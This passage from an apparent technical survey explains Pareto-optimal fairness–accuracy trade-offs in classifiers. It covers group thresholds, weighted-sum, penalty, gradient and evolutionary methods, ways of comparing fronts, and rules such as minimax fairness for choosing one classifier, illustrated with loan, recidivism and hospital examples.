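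They prove that every Pareto-optimal rule applies a threshold to each person's probability of the good outcome, with a separate threshold for each group. The proof uses swaps within a group. Suppose a bank approves some older applicants with a 50% chance of repaying and refuses others with a 70% chance. If fairness depends on approval rates, the bank can approve some of the 70% applicants in place of an equal number of the 50% applicants. The older group's approval rate and the fairness score stay the same, but the bank earns more. Any rule that doesn't use a threshold within each group allows a profitable swap like this, so it can't be Pareto-optimal.

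When every approval counts as a benefit, the bank approves people above the threshold, as earlier theorems for particular fairness constraints had found. The result changes if approval can harm people. Wilms and Heitz consider a decision-maker who gains 1 from a correct approval and loses 0.5 from a wrong one, while the person approved gains 1 if the approval is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. For a loan, an applicant who repays with probability p has an expected benefit of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 0.5. They tested about four million combinations of thresholds on two synthetic groups. For gaps in benefit above 0.18, the best rules approved people above a threshold in both groups. For smaller gaps, which made up most of the front, the best rules approved people in one of the groups only if they were below a threshold, so they refused the most promising people in that group.

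The payoffs explain this result, because some ways of levelling down the better-off group cost the bank less than others. Refusing an applicant with p = 0.9 takes 0.8 of benefit from the group and costs the bank 0.85. Refusing four applicants with p = 0.6 takes away the same benefit but costs the bank 1.6. Lending to someone with p = 0.1 also reduces the group's benefit by 0.8, but costs the bank only 0.35. This is consistent with the synthetic front, where the bank lends to everyone in the group at the point where the front switches from one kind of rule to the other.

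Wilms and Heitz point out that the applicants' payoffs could also describe a treatment that saves patients who have a disease and seriously harms those who do not. A hospital that chose a point on the lower part of the front would withhold that treatment from the patients in one group who are most likely to need it. This is a strong reason to check what decisions a point on a front implies before choosing it.

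The theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, which excludes equalised odds. But the swap argument extends to separate gaps in approval rates by sex and by age if each intersectional group can have its own threshold. This is because a swap within such a group changes none of the approval rates.

A model may reproduce group-specific thresholds without having the sensitive attribute as an input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the most accurate classifier for this situation. Under demographic parity, it chooses the outcome i with the highest value of

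ηᵢ(x) + Σₐ λᵢₐ (1 − pₐ(x)/ωₐ),

where ηᵢ(x) is the probability of outcome i, pₐ(x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group a, and ωₐ is that group's share of the population. The numbers λᵢₐ set the strength of the correction. If women are 40% of applicants and a person's features make her 40% likely to be a woman, both groups' terms are zero and nothing changes. If the features make it certain, the term in brackets is −1.5 for women and 1 for men, and the correction amounts to a separate threshold for women.

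Wilms and Heitz examined Liu and Vicente's method on the Adult data and found that its decisions followed a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other, even though the method had no access to the sensitive attribute. The cutoffs were less sharp than those of the optimal rule, and Wilms and Heitz call the observation anecdotal. If the pattern is general, then wherever the law treats explicit group thresholds as discrimination, courts or lawmakers will have to decide how to handle models that arrive at similar thresholds through other features.

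### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Fairness and accuracy do not always conflict. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, write that they "actually conflict with each other", but their example, a classifier that decides at random, shows only that a fair classifier can be inaccurate. If features and outcomes have the same distribution in both groups, a single classifier is best on every objective. Even where the groups differ, the conflict can be small. When Martinez and colleagues trained logistic regressions on Adult, their minimax method raised accuracy for men from 80.5% to 81.0% and lowered it for women from 92.3% to 91.9%. Both changes are about as large as the variation between random splits of the data.

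Some conflicts come from missing features. In the example with repayment rates of 80% and 40%, suppose the bank had not asked about savings, and that at any age 90% of people with savings repay and 10% of people without savings do. This gives the original rates if 87.5% of older applicants and 37.5% of younger ones have savings. Once the bank asks about savings, age no longer helps predict repayment, and both groups have a risk of 0.09, so the competition and the gap disappear. Other features will not do as well, and one that is informative about only one group can widen the gap, as the imagined medical test did.

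A model that is too simple can also create a conflict. Suppose the bank knows everyone's age, and that owning a car raises the repayment rate from 40% to 80% among older applicants but lowers it from 80% to 40% among younger ones. Half of each group owns a car. A model that adds one effect for age and one for cars has to give cars the same effect in both groups. If the groups are weighted equally, the best such model gives cars no effect, and each group's risk is 0.24. A model that lets the effect of cars depend on age brings both risks down to 0.20. This more flexible model can do as well on each group as the best simple model for that group, and some learning methods guarantee that it comes close.

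Wilms and Heitz found signs of this kind of limit in Liu and Vicente's results. At the point of highest accuracy, the optimal rule uses the same threshold for both groups, so knowing the sensitive attribute gives no advantage. Liu and Vicente's method was still less accurate there than thresholds applied to an ordinary logistic regression. Part of the distance between the two fronts therefore came from the method rather than conflict between groups. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about classification with more than two outcomes, where it has been unclear whether accuracy losses are intrinsic or caused by the algorithms.

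However, more flexible models need more data, and small groups have little. Martinez and colleagues tried estimating each group's outcome rates first and then combining them with the formula for the best predictor. On the hospital records, this gave 70.7% accuracy for the worst-served group, compared with 72.6% when they trained one classifier directly on everyone. A single classifier can learn from all the groups where their patterns agree. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how estimation from a finite sample affects the groups unequally, and derive confidence bands for the whole frontier. Without such bands, it is hard to tell a real trade-off from chance variation in the sample.

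Biased labels can produce a conflict that exists only in the records. Suppose that older and younger applicants with the same features all repay 60% of the time, but the bank is quicker to record a default for younger applicants, so their recorded rate is 50%. With equal weights, the best prediction is 0.55, and each group appears to lose a little accuracy by sharing a classifier. Adding weight to the younger applicants moves the prediction further from their true rate, making it less accurate for them even though the change is meant to help them. Biased labels can also hide a real conflict. If the younger applicants really repaid 70% of the time and the bank recorded 60% for both groups, the measured front would be a single point, at a prediction too low for the younger applicants.

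## How Pareto-optimal classifiers are found

Someone who knows every group's true repayment rates can get the whole front from the formula for the best predictor. A bank has only a sample of past loans and a type of model, such as a logistic regression or a neural network. The model's predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, written w below, and the bank has to search for good values of them. Search methods differ in which points of the front they can reach and in how sure we can be that the points they return are on the front.

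### Weighted sums

The simplest method is to minimise the weighted sum of group risks that led to the formula for the best predictor, but over the parameters. With λₐ for the weights, the problem is

min over w of Σₐ λₐ rₐ(w).

Each set of weights yields one classifier, and repeating the search with other weights yields others. If all the weights are positive, the classifier is Pareto optimal. A classifier that dominated it would have a lower risk for some group and a higher risk for none, so its weighted sum would be smaller and the search would have returned it. If a weight is zero, the classifier may not be Pareto optimal, because several classifiers can tie for the smallest sum and the search may not return the one that is best for the ignored group.

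Whether every Pareto-optimal classifier can be found by varying the weights depends on convexity. A loss is convex if its value halfway between any two settings of the parameters is never above the average of its values at those settings. Logistic regression has a convex loss. According to a 1968 theorem used in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026), if all the group losses are convex and at least one is strictly convex, every Pareto-optimal classifier is either the solution for some set of weights or a limit of such solutions.

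The reason is geometric. When the parameters of two models are averaged, convexity ensures that the new model's risk for each group is at most the average of the two old risks. The region made up of all achievable risks and everything worse is therefore convex. At any point on its lower edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. The theorem only requires this region above the front to be convex, which convex losses ensure. *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Kamani, Forsati and colleagues, 2021) objects to relying on a convex front because, it says, one can fail to exist even when all the objectives are convex, but the theorem does not require the front itself to be convex.

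The losses of neural networks are not convex in the parameters, and the region can then have dents. Suppose the bank has only three classifiers, with these risks for men and women:

| Classifier | Risk, men | Risk, women | Weighted sum, with weight λ on men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 20 − 10λ |
| 4 | 16% | 16% | 16 |
| 7 | 20% | 10% | 10 + 10λ |

Without Classifier 2, none of the remaining three classifiers dominates another. But the smaller of the first and last weighted sums is never above 15, so no choice of λ selects Classifier 4, even though it has the smallest worst-group risk.

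If the bank tossed a coin for each applicant to decide between Classifiers 1 and 7, both groups would have an expected risk of 15%, which is better than Classifier 4, but few banks would want to defend such a policy. When models predict probabilities, averaging two models' predictions works at least as well as choosing between them at random, because the Brier score and cross-entropy are convex in the prediction. Martinez and colleagues could describe the whole front with weights because they let the classifier take any form, including such averages. A bank that insists on one small neural network is limited to the classifiers that network can represent.

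Even in the convex case, evenly spaced weights can give badly spaced classifiers. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its risks, apart from noise, are w² for men and 10(w − 1)² for women. Weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on men give w = 0.99, 0.91 and 0.53. Equal weights therefore produce almost the best model for women, and reaching most of the front requires a weight above 0.5 on men.

### Caps and penalties on disparity

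A second method minimises one objective and puts a cap on the others:

min over w of L(w), subject to D(w) ≤ ε.

Lowering the cap ε step by step traces out a front of loss and disparity. Caps can also find classifiers that lie in dents in a front. For example, if the bank caps the men's risk at 16% and minimises the women's, only Classifiers 1 and 4 meet the cap, and the bank picks Classifier 4 because its risk for women is lower.

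Liu and Vicente tested a method of this kind, which caps the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the model's score, and found that between 70% and 80% of the resulting points were dominated. They first minimised the loss alone to find the largest useful cap, then solved the problem for evenly spaced caps from zero up to that value, using 100 caps on real data and 1,500 on synthetic data. An exact solver should do much better on this convex problem, so small numerical errors are a likely cause. When two caps are very close together, stopping the solver slightly too early on one can make its solution worse than its neighbour's on both objectives.

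Non-convex constraints cause more serious problems. When Liu and Vicente replaced demographic parity with equal opportunity on the COMPAS data, the capped method produced no reasonable trade-offs. Researchers often replace such constraints with simpler approximations, but Kamani and colleagues point out that the solution may then lie off the Pareto front.

Many fairness methods penalise disparity instead of capping it. They minimise L(w) + c · D(w), where c sets the strength of the penalty. This is a weighted sum of loss and disparity, so exact optimisation gives a point on the front for those two objectives. That point can still be dominated on group risks, as Classifier 5 was. In the earlier example, all applicants have the same features, but the repayment rate is 90% for older applicants and 60% for younger ones. Suppose the groups are equally large and the penalty applies to the gap between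 their risks.

| Penalty c | Prediction | Risk, older | Risk, younger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.113 | 0.263 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.06 |
| 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.213 | 0.243 | 0.03 |
| 0.83 or more | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

Up to a penalty of 0.5, younger applicants gain as older ones lose. Beyond it, both groups lose.

Tanji and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained logistic regressions to predict employment on three samples from the American Community Survey, with men and women as the groups. Their penalty used a measure of individual fairness, which compares the scores of people in different groups who have similar outcomes. As they varied the penalty's strength, the models moved well away from the front of group losses in all three samples. They call these models inefficient, which is true for anyone who cares only about group risks.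 Someone who also values a smaller gap for its own sake could still choose one, since Liang and colleagues' frontier includes such points when the inputs are skewed.

### Letting a fairness metric choose the weights

Tanji and colleagues propose a method called BADR that reduces a chosen disparity without leaving the front of group risks. It nests one problem inside another:

min over λ of D(w_λ), where w_λ minimises Σₐ λₐ rₐ(w).

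The inner problem is an ordinary weighted sum, which keeps the model on the Pareto front. The outer problem adjusts the weights to minimise the disparity D. The earlier APStar algorithm of Martinez and colleagues also adjusts group weights automatically, but only to reduce the worst group risk, whereas BADR accepts other metrics.

In the example above, solving the inner problem gives a prediction of 0.6 + 0.3λ, where λ is the weight on older applicants and lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible prediction is 0.6, at λ = 0, so BADR stops there, with a gap of 0.06.

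Solving the inner problem afresh for every set of weights would be slow, so the algorithm for large datasets updates everything together. Each round has three steps:

1. Change the parameters slightly to reduce the weighted sum of group losses.
2. Update a vector v that estimates how a change in the weights would affect the disparity by way of the model. It approaches −H⁻¹∇D, where ∇D is the gradient of the disparity and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss.
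3. Change each group's weight by a small multiple of −∇rₐ · v, then adjust the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1.

For strongly convex group losses, Tanji and colleagues prove that this converges to a point where no small change in the weights reduces the disparity. That point may not be the best one on the front. When they plotted disparity against the weights for two groups, they found several local minima, and a search can stop at one that isn't the lowest.

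The two-group tests used 102 datasets from the same survey, each divided by sex. On test data, BADR's average individual unfairness was 0.295, while the averages for four other ways of weighting the groups, including minimax fairness, ranged from 0.318 to 0.347. Accuracy was about 76% for all five methods.

An experiment with more groups used the employment data for every available state and year, and divided people in every way that the recorded sexes and nine racial categories allowed. Across six fairness metrics, BADR and minimax fairness both kept unfairness low on the training data. On the test data BADR did best, while minimax fairness produced more bad results on demographic parity and equal opportunity. The results pool divisions into few and many groups, so they do not show whether BADR's advantage shrinks as the number of groups grows. In a separate timing experiment with up to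 36 groups, the default solver hardly slowed beyond ten. It was limited more by the number of people, running out of memory at 25,000 on a laptop with 32 GB.

All the other methods in these comparisons also stay on the Pareto front. A penalty method might have achieved lower disparities than BADR by making every group worse off, as it does in the example.

### Steps that lower every objective

Another family of methods uses gradients instead of fixing weights in advance. The gradient of an objective lists how fast the objective rises as each parameter increases, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the objective. With several objectives, a step that lowers one may raise another.

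Suppose a model has two parameters, and at the current setting the gradient is g₁ = (4, 1) for the men's risk and g₂ = (−2, 1) for the women's. With equal weights, the average gradient is (1, 1). A step of −0.01 × (1, 1) changes the men's risk by about

−0.01 × (4 + 1) = −0.05,

and the women's by about

−0.01 × (−2 + 1) = +0.01.

Men gain and women lose. Now consider every mixture of the two gradients with weights α and 1 − α:

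α(4, 1) + (1 − α)(−2, 1) = (6α − 2, 1).

The shortest of these vectors has α = 1/3 and equals (0, 1). A step of −0.01 × (0, 1) lowers both risks by about 0.01, so men gain less than before but women gain too.

The set of all such mixtures is the *convex hull* of the gradients. For any number of objectives, the method finds the weights that minimise the length of Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ. If the shortest vector g is not zero, then gᵢ · g ≥ |g|² for every objective i, and a small enough step against g lowers every objective. If the shortest vector is zero, no direction lowers every objective, and the model is *Pareto stationary*. This happens with gradients of (4, 0) and (−2, 0), since any step that helps one group hurts the other.

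With convex objectives, a Pareto-stationary model also minimises the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the i-th objective and the αᵢ are the weights that made the shortest vector zero. Common descent directions therefore lead only to points that a weighted sum could also have found, but the final point depends on where the search started instead of on weights that someone chose.

Pareto stationarity does not guarantee Pareto optimality. In a non-convex problem, a model far from a stationary one may be better on every objective. Disparity objectives can make a model stationary without making it optimal even in convex problems. An objective usually has zero gradient at its minimum, and this makes the model Pareto-stationary because a weighted average of the gradients can put all its weight on that objective. For example, Liu and Vicente's squared covariance has zero gradient at every model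 with zero covariance, however inaccurate the model is. These models include any that gives everyone the same score, so a search that reaches one can stop there.

### Building a whole front

Common descent leads to one model per run. To find many, Liu and Vicente use the Pareto-front stochastic multi-gradient algorithm, or PF-SMG, which keeps a list of models:

1. Begin with a few random models. Their experiments begin with five.
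2. Add slightly altered copies of each model on the list.
3. From each model, make several short runs of common-descent steps, and add the final models to the list. Each step estimates its gradients from a random batch of data, so runs with the same starting point end in different places.
4. Delete every dominated model, then return to the second step.

The search ends when the list has more than 1,500 models or when one chain exceeds 1,000 steps. Liu and Vicente also remove some models from crowded parts of the list. The algorithm takes any number of smooth objectives, and they ran it with separate disparities for sex and race. It can also continue from an existing list when new data arrive, which they tried on the Adult dataset in batches of 2,000 people.

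A single run converges to a nondominated point as fast as ordinary stochastic gradient descent converges to a minimum, provided the objectives are convex. Liu and Vicente know of no convergence result for the whole front under reasonable assumptions. A gap in the plotted front may mean that no classifier exists there or that the search missed it.

Kamani and colleagues develop a related descent method that treats the disparity between each pair of groups as a separate objective. The bank's four intersectional groups therefore give seven objectives: the loss and six disparities. They prove that the method converges to Pareto-stationary points, and add a procedure that moves along the front from one solution to others that balance accuracy and fairness differently.

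### APFEx and its three update rules

*APFEx* switches between three ways of choosing the next step. It divides each gradient by the largest loss observed for that objective, so that no objective dominates just because of its units.

- *Pareto cone projection* uses the shortest vector in the convex hull. It suits situations in which the objectives mostly agree.
- *Adaptive weighting* gives more weight to objectives that have improved less. If ρₖ is the relative improvement of objective k in the last step, its weight is proportional to exp(−τρₖ). With τ = 10, a loss that fell by 10% and a disparity that fell by 2% get weights of 0.31 and 0.69.
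- *Pareto set sampling* draws random weights when the objectives have barely changed for several steps, and blends the resulting direction with the previous one.

The paper describes its objectives in two ways, and its experiments cover both. Some runs treat the attributes separately, while those that support the paper's main claim measure disparity across intersectional groups. The optimiser accepts any list of objectives.

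The paper proves convergence to a Pareto-stationary point at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof assumes that each objective is smooth and has no stationary points other than its global minima. Neural networks may not satisfy these assumptions. The guarantee also does not rule out ending at a classifier that makes the same prediction for every input.

The results on Adult and German Credit already looked like that, and the results on two other datasets suggest the same. The abstract mentions four datasets, but the experiments use five: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, 303 heart patients and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On the first four, every intersectional run has zero disparity. On COMPAS, two of the three versions are 45.8% accurate and the third is 54.2% accurate, while on the heart data the figures are 42.4% and 57.6%. Each pair adds up to 100%,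 as it would if some versions predicted one outcome for everybody and the others predicted the opposite. Whatever the cause, a model with 54.2% accuracy dominates one with 45.8% when neither has any disparity, so the search returned dominated models.

The results on CelebA are better evidence for the method. The task is to predict whether a person is smiling, and the sensitive attributes are gender and hair colour. The version that targets both demographic parity and equal opportunity is 84.9% accurate, one point below a model without fairness objectives. It reduces the two largest gaps from about 20 points each to 2.5 and 0.6. However, Padh and colleagues' method comes close, with 84.2% accuracy and gaps of 3.4 and 0.7 points. If the paper followed its stated rule and measured gaps across intersectional groups only for intersectional runs, the test was harder for APFEx.

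These experiments don't show whether combining gradients works better than a weighted sum with well-chosen weights. *APFEx* fixes the weight on prediction loss at 0.1 and compares its method with other fairness algorithms, while Liu and Vicente compare PF-SMG with caps. A direct test would give a weighted sum the same computing time to try different weights, on the same model and data. In convex problems, the weighted sum could reach every point that the gradient method reaches, so any advantage of the gradient method would come from speed or a better spread of points. With neural networks, the gradient method could also have an advantage in reaching points in the dents that weighted sums miss.

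### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary methods need no gradients, so they can work with actual approval rates instead of smooth substitutes, and with models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The most common evolutionary method is NSGA-II. It sorts a population of candidates into layers, with the nondominated ones first, then those that only the first layer dominates, and so on. It keeps the best layers, favours candidates in sparsely covered regions, and produces new candidates by combining and randomly altering the survivors. Evolutionary methods need a lot of computation because testing a candidate usually means training a complete model.

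*APFEx* cites work by Valdivia and others (2021) that applied evolutionary algorithms to accuracy and fairness, but excludes it from the comparison because it handles only one sensitive attribute. FOMO, the method La Cava (2023) presents in *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models*, handles several. It searches over the weights that training gives to individual people. A dataset of 40,000 people would need 40,000 weights, so FOMO can instead evolve a small "meta-model" that calculates each person's weight from their sensitive attributes. If these attributes are all categorical, everyone in an intersectional group gets the same weight, so training again minimises a weighted sum of group risks.

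La Cava argues for returning a set of models because nobody knows beforehand how much fairness will increase the error. Limiting the difference in error rates between groups to one percentage point might raise the overall error by 1% on one dataset and by 50% on another. He reports that his method finds better sets of trade-offs than earlier methods do on several real problems.

d'Aloisio and Moussa (2026) introduce FairRF, which uses NSGA-II to search over settings for a random forest. Each candidate specifies five forest settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, plus the share of sensitive attribute values to flip in the training data, from 10% to 100%. Flipping sex, for example, records some men as women and vice versa. Recorded sex carries no information during training when 50% of values are flipped, whereas flipping 100% keeps all the information but swaps the categories,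 so the finished model applies to women what it learned from men.

The two objectives are accuracy and the gap in approval rates. The algorithm starts with 50 of the 13,230 possible combinations and runs for 25 generations, which takes about ten minutes on a 32-processor machine. It returns the best candidates it has tried, but untried combinations could be better.

FairRF's gains over an ordinary random forest vary by dataset and attribute. With sex as the attribute, the gap fell from 19.1 points to an average of 16.4 across FairRF's solutions on Adult, and from 17.0 to an average of 8.8 on COMPAS. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases. With race as the attribute on COMPAS, the gap stayed at 15 points, and a random search over the same settings did about as well.

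### Comparing fronts

Comparing two methods that each return a set of classifiers requires a way to compare the sets. One common measure is *hypervolume*, the size of the region that a set dominates, bounded by a reference point that is worse than every classifier in the comparison. With two objectives, hypervolume is an area.

Suppose one method finds Classifiers 1 and 2 from the earlier examples, with risks of (10%, 20%) and (13%, 16%). Another finds Classifiers 2 and 6, and Classifier 6 has risks of (5%, 30%). With a reference point of (30%, 30%), the areas are

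- 200 + 238 − 170 = 268 for the first method,
- 238 + 0 = 238 for the second.

The first two terms are the areas that each classifier dominates, and the subtraction removes their overlap. With a reference point of (40%, 40%), the areas are

- 600 + 648 − 540 = 708 for the first method,
- 648 + 350 − 270 = 728 for the second.

The ranking reverses because a more distant reference point gives more weight to extreme classifiers. A hypervolume comparison therefore depends on the choice of reference point, which has nothing to do with the classifiers.

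Other measures separate quality from coverage. *Purity* is the share of a method's points that remain nondominated when the points from all methods are pooled. Two measures of spread give the size of the largest gap in the front and how evenly its points are spaced. Liu and Vicente used all of these measures to compare PF-SMG with caps on 40 datasets, half of them synthetic and half drawn from Adult. The capped method had slightly higher purity after they removed the dominated points from its results. PF-SMG had better spread and hypervolume, and needed less computing time per point. A decision-maker who wants one good classifier at a known level of disparity might therefore prefer caps, while PF-SMG better shows the available range.

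d'Aloisio and Moussa count nondominated points to compare FairRF with FairHOME, a method for intersectional fairness. In their description, FairHOME makes altered copies of the data that cover every combination of the sensitive attributes, trains a classifier on each copy and combines the results. They ran both on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, pooled the solutions and counted how many on the joint front came from each method. FairRF had more than any of three versions of FairHOME for every pairing of an accuracy measure with a fairness measure.

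These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because a method that returns many solutions has more chances to place some on the joint front. d'Aloisio and Moussa say that they avoid this by averaging FairRF's solutions when a competing method returns only one classifier, but the averaged scores may not match those of any classifier a bank could use. However, they describe the count as covering all the solutions that each method returned.

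One of the paper's two kinds of intersectional measure also has a problem. The paper describes it as an average over groups, but for approval rates the printed formula averages the rates rather than the gaps between them, so a classifier that approved nobody would get a perfect score. The other kind takes the largest gap between any two intersectional groups and does not have this problem.

### From training data to new applicants

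All these methods compare classifiers on a sample, and a search that tries many classifiers tends to keep those that did well on that sample by chance. Suppose a bank measures approval rates for 100 older women and 100 older men, and the true rates are near 60%. The measured gap then has a standard error of about 7 points. A classifier with a true gap of 7 points will show no gap, or one in the opposite direction, about one time in six. If the search compares hundreds of classifiers, some of those on the measured front are probably there because of sampling error.

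Tanji and colleagues found that every method they tried was less fair on test data than on training data, though the difference was smallest for BADR. They consider how the selected model behaves on new data an important open question. Liu and Vicente plotted their Pareto fronts for the Adult dataset on test data, but COMPAS was so small that they used the whole dataset for both training and testing. The reduction they found in the gap between black and white defendants may therefore be smaller for new defendants.

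A common safeguard is to divide the data into three parts, one for training the models, one for selecting the front and one for the final measurements. FairRF's overview describes such a split, with 50% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. However, d'Aloisio and Moussa later write that the search scores its candidates on the test data. If the program did that, the reported front is too optimistic.

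## How one classifier is chosen from the Pareto front

Pareto optimality does not determine which point on the front to choose. The bank's Classifier 1 errs on 10% of men and 20% of women, and its Classifier 2 errs on 13% of men and 16% of women, so the choice between them depends on how much a mistake about a man should count relative to a mistake about a woman. Every rule for choosing a point involves a judgement about this. Standard training counts each applicant's loss equally. This is defensible, since nobody's loss matters more because of their group, but it gives small groups little influence over the result. Other rules compare groups instead of individuals, and they differ in which group they prioritise.

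### Minimax Pareto fairness

Martinez and colleagues give priority to the group with the highest risk. Their minimax Pareto classifier h* is the solution of

min over Pareto-optimal h of ( max over a of rₐ(h) ).

For the bank this is Classifier 2, whose worst-group risk is 16%, compared with 20% for Classifier 1. Classifier 4 has the same worst-group risk as Classifier 2, but the restriction to Pareto-optimal classifiers excludes it because Classifier 2 dominates it. The rule reflects the view that a system is only as good as its performance for the group it serves worst, which Martinez and colleagues describe as a design choice.

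Their algorithm, APStar, looks for group weights whose weighted sum leads to this classifier. After training a first classifier with some initial weights, it repeats three steps:

1. Mark every group whose risk is at least as high as the lowest worst-group risk found so far.
2. Move the weights part of the way towards a target that divides all the weight equally among the marked groups.
3. Train again with the new weights, and keep the new classifier if its worst-group risk is the lowest yet.

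With the setting Martinez and colleagues used, the weights move half the way in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. The steps can get longer again after an improvement.

In the earlier example, all applicants have the same features, and 80% of the older ones and 40% of the younger ones repay. Equal weights give a prediction of 0.6 and risks of 0.20 for older applicants and 0.28 for younger ones. APStar marks the younger applicants and moves the weights on older and younger applicants from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75). The new prediction is 0.5 and both risks are 0.25, which is the minimax solution. Real problems usually need more rounds, and Martinez and colleagues allowed up to 20 when each round meant training a model. They have not proved that APStar always converges, because they could not rule out the weights cycling, but it found suitable weights every time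 in their simulations.

The rule made a large difference on the hospital records. The classifier uses notes from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die. Balanced sampling, the middle row of the table, draws training examples equally from the eight combinations of age (under or over 55), ethnicity (white or non-white) and outcome.

| Accuracy | All patients | Average of the eight groups | Worst group |
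|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| Balanced sampling | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% |

Balanced sampling alone achieved most of the gain for the worst group. The gain also had little to do with age or ethnicity, because the main problem with standard training was that the model rarely predicted death for anyone. It correctly classified about 98% of survivors in every demographic group, but only 19% to 35% of the patients who died. Among older patients who died, it was right for 19.0% of non-white patients and 21.2% of white patients.

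The fall in average accuracy is also less alarming than it looks, because these figures imply that about 11% of the patients died. A model that predicted survival for everybody would therefore have been about 89% accurate, almost as good as standard training. By a rough calculation, the minimax classifier correctly predicted about 60 more deaths per 1,000 patients and wrongly predicted death for about 190 more survivors. Whether three false alarms are acceptable for one more correct warning depends on what doctors do with the warnings. A hospital could probably have had much of the same effect by lowering the threshold at which the standard model predicts death, because when the groups are simply the two outcomes, changing the weights in the formula for the best predictor rescales everyone's predicted probability but leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

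On the Adult dataset, where Martinez and colleagues formed four groups from sex and ethnicity, the minimax method barely improved worst-group accuracy. With logistic regression, that accuracy was 80.6% under both standard training and the minimax method. A neural network trained with the minimax method reached 80.9%, but its results varied by 0.6 points between random splits of the data, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

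### A game between a learner and a regulator

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, treat the same problem as a game. A learner chooses the classifier, and a regulator sets the group weights against it. In each round:

1. The learner trains the classifier with the smallest weighted sum of group risks.
2. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · rₐ), where η is a step size and rₐ is the group's risk under the new classifier.

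The weights start at the groups' shares of the data, which are 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women at the bank. If the first classifier errs on 10% of men and 20% of women and η is 1, the weights become 0.6 × e^0.1 = 0.663 and 0.4 × e^0.2 = 0.489. They are then rescaled to sum to 1, which gives 0.58 and 0.42, so women count for slightly more in the next round.

The method returns the classifiers from all the rounds, and the bank picks one of them at random for each decision. This can achieve compromises that no single classifier offers. For example, a coin toss between Classifiers 1 and 7 gives both groups a 15% risk. The bank would then have to explain to a rejected applicant that another draw might have led to approval.

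Unlike APStar, this method has a bound on the number of rounds. With K groups, ln K / (2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the worst-group risk within ε of the lowest possible value. If ε is one percentage point, that is about 6,900 rounds for 4 groups and 15,900 for 24, so the number of rounds grows slowly as groups are added. However, every round trains a complete model, and the proof assumes that the learner always finds the best one. That is realistic for linear regression, but nobody knows an efficient way to minimise the error rate, so Diana and colleagues use approximations for classification. The bound also applies only to the training data. How well the result carries over to new people depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

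The groups may overlap, which Martinez and colleagues do not allow. The bank could list women, people of 60 and over, and women of 60 and over as three separate groups, and an older woman would receive extra weight from each. When Diana and colleagues tried this on COMPAS with groups by race and by sex at once, the worst group's error was about 32.5%. A method that equalised the errors raised every group's error to between 38% and 39%.

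A second version of the game minimises the average loss while keeping every group's risk below a cap γ:

min over h of L(h), subject to rₐ(h) ≤ γ for every group a.

If several classifiers share the lowest worst-group risk, this version picks the one with the lowest average loss. It also lets a decision-maker accept a slightly higher worst-group risk to get a much lower average loss. On COMPAS, Diana and colleagues capped the share of non-reoffenders whom the classifier wrongly predicts to reoffend. Minimising the highest group rate alone is useless here, because a classifier that predicts no new offences brings the rate to zero in every group but errs on 44% of defendants. Allowing a rate of up to 5% in each group reduced the overall error to 39%. The proven bound on the number of rounds is much weaker for this version. For four groups and an ε of one point, it is about 250 billion, so it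 shows only that the method converges eventually.

### Regret and relative improvement

A group can have a high risk because the classifier neglects it, or because its outcomes are hard to predict. Minimax regret tries to count only the neglect. The regret of group a is

rₐ(h) − rₐ*,

where rₐ* is the lowest risk that any available classifier achieves for the group, which is the group's coordinate of the ideal point. The rule picks the classifier whose largest regret is smallest.

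Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, object that one point of regret can be a small part of what one group stands to gain and nearly everything for another. They measure relative improvement instead:

ρₐ(h) = ( rₐ(h₀) − rₐ(h) ) / ( rₐ(h₀) − rₐ* ).

Here h₀ is a baseline that makes the same prediction for everyone. A group's ρ is 1 if the classifier is as good for that group as any available one, 0 if it is only as good as the baseline, and negative if it is worse. The rule picks the classifier whose smallest ρ across groups is largest.

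The choice between the bank's two Pareto-optimal classifiers depends heavily on the selection rule. The ideal point is (10%, 16%). A baseline that approves everyone errs on the 20% of men and 40% of women who would default, while one that refuses everyone errs on the 80% of men and 60% of women who would repay.

| Rule | Classifier 1 (10%, 20%) | Classifier 2 (13%, 16%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
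| Standard training: average error | 14.0% | 14.2% | 1 |
| Minimax: highest risk | 20% | 16% | 2 |
| Minimax regret: highest regret | 4 points | 3 points | 2 |
| Relative improvement, baseline approves everyone: lowest ρ | 83% | 70% | 1 |
| Relative improvement, baseline refuses everyone: lowest ρ | 91% | 96% | 2 |

The last two rows differ only in the baseline. Han and colleagues accept that the result depends on the baseline and recommend one that people can interpret, such as the more common outcome. For the bank, that means approving everyone. But the bank could argue that refusal is the natural baseline, since an applicant has no loan until the bank grants one.

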